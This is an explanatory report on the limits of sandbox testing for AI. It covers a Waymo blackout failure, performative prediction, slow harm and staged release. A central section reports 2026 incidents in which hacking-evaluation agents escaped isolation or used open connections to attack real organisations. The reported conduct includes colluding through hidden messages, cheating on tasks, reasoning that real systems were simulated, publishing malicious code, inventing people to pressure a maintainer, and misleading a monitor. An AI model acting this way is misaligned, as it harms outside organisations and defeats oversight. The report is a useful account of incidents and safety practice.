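Waymo's fleet failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, although most of its cars handled most junctions correctly. A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, the assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions, which made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

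In a test of a single car, the assistant is always free to answer it. Suppose a company's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and usually get 20, so every car gets a quick reply. A power cut raises requests to 50 a minute. The backlog grows by ten a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait five minutes, even though nothing is wrong with it. Cars blocking the road while they wait send no new requests, which slows the backlog's growth.

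The evening looks worse by some measures than by others. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the later filing, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, not all of them at dark lights. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

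The city's agencies described the effect on emergency services in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was therefore overloaded at the same time as the remote assistants.

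The agencies found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They acknowledge they cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. They also think their staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

A better sandbox could probably have caught this failure. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw it as an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was much smaller, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company could have used records from those power cuts to work out how often a car asks for help at a dark traffic light, then simulated several hundred cars sharing one team of assistants.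 It also had a warning about the hotline in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls over four hours without getting an effective response.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes address the cause the company identified, but outsiders can't easily judge whether they are enough, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote assistants it has for each car, or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic.

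The power cut also shows why the 3/n bound can mislead when applied to a fleet. The bound assumes independent runs, but 829 cars that meet the same blackout and depend on the same assistants are closer to one large trial than to 829 independent ones.

### Systems that change what they measure

A prediction can become wrong because people believe it. Suppose an app tells the farmers of a district whether to grow onions or millet. Onions pay better than millet when they fetch more than 20 rupees a kilo. If x farms grow onions, the price in rupees is

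price = 40 − x/250

At first 2,500 farms grow onions and the price is 30 rupees, so the app recommends onions. In a trial, another 50 farms take its advice. The price slips to 29.80, and all 50 do well. The developer then releases the app, and 4,000 more farms take its advice instead of 50. With 6,500 farms growing onions, the price falls to 14 rupees, and the app's users would have earned more from millet.

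After that harvest the developer retrains the app, which now recommends millet. The 4,000 farms switch, and the price goes back up to 30. The app gives the wrong advice every year, although each forecast fits the previous year's prices perfectly.

Researchers call this performative prediction. Let θ be a model, D₀ the data from before its release, and D(θ) the data the world produces once people act on the model. A sandbox measures the model's error on D₀, but the model's users experience its error on D(θ). Retraining stops changing the model only if it reaches one that remains the best choice on the data it causes. In the example, the app could recommend onions to 2,500 of its 4,000 users. Then 5,000 farms would grow onions, the price would be 20 rupees, and nobody would gain by switching crops.

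Farmers can produce such swings without any software. In the 1920s, economists described a cycle in which farmers bred more pigs when the price was high, then drove the price down by bringing them to market at the same time. An app could make the swings sharper by giving everyone the same advice on the same day.

Something similar may have happened at the Glasgow hospital where staff came to agree more often with an AI system that read X-rays. If they had started to defer to the AI, the dashboard that tracked their agreement was partly measuring the AI's influence on them rather than its accuracy.

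A sandbox prevents this kind of failure from appearing because it limits how many people follow the system's advice. The 50 farms in the trial were safe because there were so few of them. Maharashtra's planned pilot has the same limitation, because its 10,000 farmers are probably too few to move the price of onions much.

### Slow harm

One or two seasons are too short to show a gradual loss of soil or wildlife. Suppose a fertiliser program causes a field to lose 0.5% of its organic matter each year. Soil is patchy, so individual samples from the field typically differ from the average by about 5%. If a tester takes n samples before the trial and n after it, chance alone will typically shift the difference between the two averages by

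5% × √(2/n)

The real loss should be at least twice that to stand out clearly. After two years the field has lost about 1%, so the tester needs 200 samples each time. After ten years the loss is about 5%, and eight samples are enough.

A well-funded sandbox could include 200 samples, but they would not correct for the weather, which affects the whole field at once. A wet spring in the second year could hide the loss or cause a similar one. A neighbouring field without the program would help separate the program's effect from the weather's, as the split fields did in Britain's trials of genetically modified crops.

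Some harm appears only after a test ends. If a weeding robot removes the plants that feed insects, birds may raise fewer chicks, but a count may look normal for several years while the adults survive. Soil can also absorb damage for a while before yields drop, so a tester who measured only yield during that time would record a success.

Past losses in farming built up this way. By a widely cited estimate, the preference for a few plant varieties has eliminated more than 75% of crop genetic diversity, though no single harvest would have looked alarming.

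A government could run a sandbox on public land for ten years, but the software would probably change many times in that period. The trial would be more useful for studying a practice that outlasts any one program, such as mechanical weeding, than for approving a particular robot.

### How far larger simulations can help

Developers can answer some of these objections by simulating whole fleets and markets and by replaying field data. The table shows what these methods could add and what would still be missing.

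| Source of failure | What a better sandbox could add | What has to come from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Many more runs of the dangerous scenarios | How often those scenarios occur |
| Conditions nobody listed | Stress tests and replays of past incidents | Combinations that nobody has thought of |
| People who adapt | Hired attackers who learn from each attempt | What people try when they have something to gain |
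| Many copies together | A simulated fleet with its support staff | How other drivers and the emergency services react |
| Systems that change what they measure | A simulated market | How strongly people and prices respond |
| Slow harm | Models based on long-running field studies | Years of measurements under the new practice |

Simulation works best when the missing information is a number that someone can measure separately. For example, a team testing an autonomous orchard sprayer can simulate a dirty lens by smearing the camera images. If the sprayer fails in 500 of 1,000 such runs, and the lens is dirty in 1% of real tasks, dirty lenses will cause failures in 0.5% of all tasks. The team can measure how often lenses get dirty by fitting cameras to ordinary tractors, without sending an autonomous sprayer into an orchard.

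For the same reason, a simulated fleet would have had a good chance of revealing the queue in San Francisco. The number of cars and assistants was known, and smaller power cuts had provided data on the requests. It is harder to simulate how human drivers behave in a blackout when several driverless cars are stopped at the junction ahead, because few people had faced that before.

Replaying field data, for example in a digital twin, is a good way to check what a new version would have seen and how it would have responded at first. But the other people in a recording can't react to what the new version does differently. Suppose a car waited two minutes at a dark junction, but with new software it sets off after ten seconds in the replay. The recorded drivers will carry on as if it were still waiting, and one of them may drive through it.

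Developers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react, but the model of human behaviour behind them will come from recordings of people around cars that waited. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, simulated patients behaved much more uniformly than real ones, so developers would be unwise to assume that simulated drivers are accurate without checking them against real traffic.

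The same problem limits a simulated onion market. Data from past harvests can give a first estimate of the slope in the example, because they show how much the price falls in a good year. But those data don't include traders who know what the app will recommend and buy or sell before the farmers have planted. Simulating thousands of traders would not help if they all followed a rule the developer had guessed.

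Rehearsals could provide some of the missing information. San Francisco's agencies want the state to require operators of driverless cars to test their emergency plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, if the city asks, in exercises on the road. Dispatchers could also all call the hotline at once when there is no emergency to find out whether anyone answers, but that wouldn't show how many of the company's staff could get to work after an earthquake.

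## What happens when the isolation fails?

A sandboxed test can harm outsiders even before a product's release. Between January and July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real computer systems whose owners had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have each published accounts of what went wrong.

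The tests were mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Released models come with filters that block most hacking. These testers switch the filters off to find out the most a model could do if misused, so they depend more on isolation than other testers do.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

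OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack partly to tasks that may have had no solution. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents working on these 198 rarely gave up. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they began leaving one another messages in the software service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their task.

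Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the software service. The security team rebuilt it and closed one route, but the leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed, and the agents soon found another way out. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own tests four days later. According to The Decoder, the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and Hugging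 Face had already contacted the FBI.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. In each incident, Claude had got into a real organisation's systems.

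Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the test machines had a working internet connection, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Claude's prompt described the machines as offline and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in.

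Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this does not measure how often AI agents attack outsiders during tests. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, in which Claude attacked the same company each time. Counting incidents instead of runs gives one in 47,000. The search also missed some runs, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but the first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million records for signs of internet access. None of these totals gives the narrower figure a tester would want, such as how often an agent attacks outsiders when it has an open connection and a task it cannot finish.

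### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

The three models in the incidents Anthropic first reported behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It recognised that the website it had found was real but assumed the site was part of the exercise, and downloaded user data. When Anthropic later replayed the run from points during the attack, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero.

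Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Through one of them, the model got into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it could go ahead, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

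The third, an unreleased research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. Later it realised that it had broken into a real company's system, and it stopped without prompting.

In July, Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had backed away, the model backed away again in only about 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

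The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test program kept the command to quit from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. Telling an agent to stop when it is stuck only helps if it has a working way to do so.

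### Open access on purpose

AISI's case was different because its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

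Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44. The runs were not independent, because agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol, for instance, reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

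### Realism against isolation

AISI had a good reason to open the connection, since a real attacker would have one. An agent that can't download an ordinary tool may fail at a task it would easily complete for a criminal, and testers would then underestimate the danger. But each connection that makes a test more realistic is also a possible way out. OpenAI's software service was a compromise that gave the agents tools but kept them off the open internet, and they escaped through it. A stricter compromise would be to copy a fixed set of tools into the sandbox beforehand, but some agents would then fail because they needed a tool nobody had thought to include.

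A realistic sandbox can also make it harder for an agent to notice that isolation has failed, because testers fill the fictional network with convincing companies and websites. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. A model that assumes this outside the sandbox mistakes the real world for a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness. A prompt that wrongly says the agent has no internet access makes this mistake more likely.

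Even if a test network contains only invented companies, with nothing to steal or damage, the agent that the testers put there can do harm outside it when the isolation fails. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company when it published its code, but the company's scanner installed the code automatically, as it does with other new software. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which gave a skilled agent without filters plenty of time to reach someone outside the test network.

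### Bad tests or bad behaviour?

Some observers saw no sign of "rogue" AI in any of this. They argued that testers who tell a model to hack shouldn't be surprised when it does, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison said AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off (Willison, 2026). Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Inside AI Policy that AISI's agents had gone beyond their assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". He compared them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

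There is good evidence that the tests were at fault. An OpenAI model made the same mistake as Opus 4.7 in Irregular's environment, where the fictional target again shared its name with a real site. Two companies' models are unlikely to have failed in the same way by coincidence. The lack of ordinary safeguards also mattered. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

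Agents behaved differently under the same conditions, which bad tests do not explain. Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left. At AISI, a fault in the prompt made some tasks look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run and gave the model stronger evidence that the system was real at the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original route only after being told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

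Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and the newer ones did serious harm only when they had correctly concluded that the setting was fake. But all the models took the same test, so the test itself is unlikely to explain the large difference between them.

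In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but by September it had concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish its task. It also regretted relying on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Part of the fault may lie in Anthropic's decision to train Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees had found the version without them more usable, but the company now considers the omission a mistake.

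Both explanations therefore seem right, though not equally for every incident. A properly sealed environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, however badly its models were inclined to behave. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Only live monitoring or the agents' own restraint could then have protected Hugging Face, but the monitoring was off and too few of the agents held back.

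### Pauses, reviews and investigations

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new program now blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced safeguards must check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task can be solved. They must also let the model try to escape under close supervision before a test. Their prompts must give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than describe the connection, because the description may be wrong.

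A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviewed records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI no longer grants internet access by default and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

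All three organisations turned to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact unpublished information. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and lets the company's employees share confidential information. AISI was still settling the scope of its own review in August. One of the three investigators who went to OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. Anthropic has since called for a verifiable, industry-wide way to pace the development of advanced AI.

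The legal consequences are unsettled. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking laws usually concern people who break in knowingly, and that it is unclear how they apply to a company whose agent broke in during a test. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the EU's AI Act covered these cases.

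*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Act exempts research, but the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during that research. If the exemption does cover attacks on outsiders, outsiders will have the least protection under the Act while developers are still finding out what a model can do.

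### What this means for farm AI

Little of this applies to a model that only answers questions about crops, because it has no tools to reach another computer. The risk grows once a developer lets the model order fertiliser or send messages to growers. An agent that can't place an order might look for an unauthorised way to do it, and this tendency also appears outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave its models simulated software jobs that they could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

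The open connection at Irregular was a human mistake, and the same mistake could cause an accident even in a test of a simple program, such as a farm robot's control program, that is unlikely to search for a way out of its sandbox. Suppose engineers test an irrigation controller on a simulated farm, but someone has left it connected to the pumps of a real one. The controller turns on the water for the simulated plants and floods a real field. It has worked as designed, and the simulator's records look normal. The engineers could have prevented the flood by disconnecting the real pumps and checking at the pumps that no command got through.

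## What should come between the sandbox and full deployment?

A developer whose system has done well in a sandbox can take several intermediate steps before releasing it to everyone. Each step carries a little more risk but produces evidence that a sandbox can't.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Whether live data arrives complete and on time, and how accurate the system is on current cases | How people respond to the outputs |
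| Supervised field trial | How the system copes with real surroundings, and how often a person has to step in | What would have happened without that person |
| Limited release | How ordinary users treat the system | Rare failures, and effects that need many users |
| Randomised comparison | Whether the system caused the results | Whether the results hold elsewhere or after an update |
| Monitoring with the power to withdraw | Gradual changes and rarer failures | How to prevent the first cases of harm |

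### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data where people will eventually use it, but its outputs are only logged and nobody acts on them. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there are no formal guidelines for these trials. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the head of a project to write such guidelines wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

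A silent trial can expose a model that depends on information doctors don't have yet. Suppose a model detects a disease partly from a blood test that doctors order only once they suspect that disease. In old records the result is already in the file, so the model looks excellent. On live data, the model has to predict before anyone has ordered the test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns about such models and says that running them silently on a hospital's live data can show which information is missing or late.

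Silent trials can also reveal more ordinary faults. Campanella and colleagues built software for silent trials of AI that reads tissue slides, and three institutions have used it. Its log lets a hospital count the eligible patients the system overlooked and the jobs that crashed, and check how long each result took.

Hiding the outputs also stops them from affecting the results used to judge the model. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted on admission how long each heart patient would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, when clinicians could not see the predictions. Staff who saw a forecast of ten days might have planned the discharge for the tenth day and made the forecast come true.

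### A silent run in Boston

Cancer drugs called immune checkpoint inhibitors can make the immune system attack healthy organs. Up to 40% of patients have these side effects, but doctors often record them only in free text, which is slow to search. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches these notes for six side effects, including inflammation of the lungs and heart. For each one, it records the severity, whether the doctor blamed the drug, and how certain the doctor was.

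They scored it mainly with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right (P) with the share of real cases found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting current side effects. From May to July 2025, it then read 884 new notes in near-real time, with its outputs hidden, and scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

Those figures either exaggerate or understate the drop, because the live scores mix detection with the judgements about blame and certainty. Comparing one judgement at a time is fairer. For whether the doctor blamed the drug, the score fell from at least 0.92 on old notes to 0.77 on live ones. The system did worst on severity, agreeing with human reviewers in only 549 of the 884 notes, or 62%.

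Results on the old notes were also a poor guide to which conditions the system would detect well in live use. The developers had tuned its instructions on 26 notes about lung inflammation, which was then one of the two conditions it detected best. In the live run, lung inflammation had the lowest combined score of the six conditions.

Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the notes. Doctors had written the live notes years later, on different templates, about a wider range of cases. These explanations are plausible, but the silent run didn't test them separately. It did let the team find the problem before any clinician relied on the system.

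### What shadow mode misses

Shadow mode can't show how people will respond to a system's outputs, because nobody acts on them. For example, 30 false alarms a day on a ward may teach nurses to ignore the real ones, but in shadow mode those alarms are only logged. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* therefore warns against treating a shadow-mode run as evidence of benefit. In Britain, a chest X-ray system ran in shadow mode with its outputs hidden from radiologists. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* says this removed the risk of automation bias. For the same reason, the run couldn't measure how much the system would bias radiologists in use.

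In a separate experiment, Gallifant and colleagues had seventeen clinical trial staff review notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the share of notes in which they graded all six current side effects correctly rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. On one set of notes, agreement between reviewers rose from 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The system may have helped them read unclear notes in the same way, or they may have copied the same mistakes from it. The results don't show which, and the experiment did not measure whether any patient was better off.

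For machines that move, shadow mode has the same limit as a replayed recording. In a car, for example, the log shows when the software would have braked and the human driver didn't, but not what would have happened if the software had braked.

### Releasing a system to a few people

A supervised field trial lets the system act while someone stands ready to stop it. For AI agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which a person approves the agent's actions, the agent has limited privileges, and the laboratory has tested a fallback. Supervision makes the trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If a supervisor stops the system five times in 2,000 tasks, those stops may have prevented anywhere from zero to five accidents.

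A developer can learn more from a limited release by choosing the first users at random. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, did this with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to alert clinicians to possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Both groups worked in the same clinics over the same period, so they were comparable.

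During the release, Penda quickly reviewed any case in which a patient was harmed. Its staff also watched clinicians at work and found that slow computer systems often kept the advice from arriving in time, a problem that testing before the release had missed.

Developers who divide a release into parts can withdraw one part and keep the rest. Regulators can do the same, as when California ordered Waymo off freeways but not city streets.

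Such a decision is easier if someone has set the conditions for it beforehand. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's health, proposes suspending a system when it lacks required inputs or its performance leaves preset limits. Few organisations seem to have set such conditions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* finds wide support for monitoring but little agreement on what result should trigger action. In a review it cites, 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also finds little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models.

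### The ARIA programme

America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the same AI applications through three kinds of test in a pilot of its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot included seven applications from five organisations, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications were chatbots for planning meals, planning trips or discussing television series without giving away the plot.

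In *model testing*, NIST gave each chatbot a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest a recipe with an ingredient the user couldn't eat. In *field testing*, people used it for a task like their own, such as planning a meal they would enjoy. Annotators then rated the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

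NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the chatbot is unreliable or unfit for its task.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The applications did different jobs, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The television guide had its worst results with ordinary users, while the meal planner had its worst on the fixed prompts. A developer who had run only the model tests would have worried about the meal planner and been fairly satisfied with the television guide.

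Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, offer several explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the model may handle automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Missed faults can't fully explain the scores, since the annotators also rated the field conversations and gave them 3.56. The prompts seem a more likely cause, because all eight concerned the same Fourth of July barbecue, with variations such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget.

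The television guide's field testers found it unhelpful and incomplete, but the typical tester reported no spoilers. The guide may have avoided spoilers by telling people too little. Someone who hasn't seen a series may also not recognise a spoiler.

These results are preliminary. The pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. NIST had designed the programme with several thousand field testers in mind. The field testers were also following instructions, so their test was closer to a realistic exercise than to a limited release. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA does not certify products. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

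### A release plan for the invented sprayer

The hypothetical orchard sprayer completed 300 clean runs in its shed, but two large gaps remained in the evidence. Nobody had compared its synthetic images with a real orchard, and it had never worked outdoors. The manufacturer can start to close the first gap in shadow mode, by fitting the cameras and computer to ordinary sprayers with human drivers. The software logs when it would have stopped, and the team checks the log against what was there.

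The next step is a supervised trial in an orchard closed to pickers, with water in the tank and dummies standing, crouching and kneeling among the trees. If that goes well, 20 machines start real work. Each does one task a day for 100 days while a supervisor watches, ready to stop it remotely. A task counts as a failure if the machine sprays someone or doesn't stop at least three metres short of them.

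If no machine fails in 2,000 tasks, the 3/n rule from the section on open-world failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.15%, or up to 15 failures a day in a fleet of 10,000.

#### Why 2,000 tasks count for fewer

The bound assumes that the tasks are independent, but a machine that works the same rows every day meets the same slopes, trees and people. Statisticians often correct for this with

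n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m the number on each farm, and n_eff the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results on one farm are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

Suppose ρ is only 0.01. If the 20 machines work on five farms, each farm has 400 tasks, and the 2,000 tasks are worth about 400 independent ones. The bound rises to about 0.75%. If each machine works on a different farm, the same 2,000 tasks are worth about 1,000, and the bound is 0.3%. The manufacturer can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures, so it would have to guess ρ or estimate it from a more common event, such as unnecessary stops.

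Some faults depend almost entirely on the orchard. If one orchard in ten has shiny bird netting that blinds the cameras, a trial at five randomly chosen orchards has a 59% chance of including none with the netting, compared with 12% for a trial at twenty. Running the machines for another 100 days at the same orchards wouldn't change either figure.

#### When to expand, pause and withdraw

The manufacturer therefore puts one machine on each of 20 farms and publishes its rule before the first one starts.

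| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expand to 100 machines | 2,000 tasks with no failures, complete records, and no intervention that may have prevented a failure |
| Pause every machine | One failure, one intervention that may have prevented a failure, a faulty remote stop, or a day of missing records |
| Resume | The team has found and fixed the cause, and repeated the event in the sandbox; after any change to the software, the count restarts at zero |
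| Withdraw | The same fault returns after a repair, the team can't find a cause within 30 days, or a machine seriously injures someone |

Treating interventions as possible failures is harsh, because a nervous supervisor may stop a machine that was about to stop by itself. The team can replay the sensor records to check whether it would have stopped, but if the answer is unclear, they count the intervention as a failure.

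The rule will sometimes pass an unreliable sprayer or pause a reliable one. If the tasks were independent, a sprayer that failed once in 1,000 tasks on average would still have about a 14% chance of completing all 2,000 without a failure. One that failed once in 10,000 would have about an 18% chance of being paused. Requiring more tasks would catch more unreliable sprayers but also pause more reliable ones.

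The manufacturer would lose money from a pause, so somebody else, such as an engineer employed by the growers' insurer, should be able to order one. Growers also need to keep an ordinary sprayer. Apple scab, a fungal disease, spreads in wet weather, and a grower who can't spray for a week may lose much of the crop. Without a fallback, everyone would be under pressure to keep using a machine they had doubts about.

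When the rollout reaches 100 machines, the manufacturer could offer the sprayer to 200 growers and draw lots to decide who gets it first. The other 100 would keep driving their own sprayers for a season. Comparing the two groups would show whether the machine uses less pesticide or controls disease better. Serious injuries would probably be too rare to compare.

### Is the public being used as a test subject?

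Critics can fairly object that a staged release experiments on people who never agreed to it. The grower signs a contract, but the pickers who work around the machine do not, and a walker on a footpath may not know that it is being tested.

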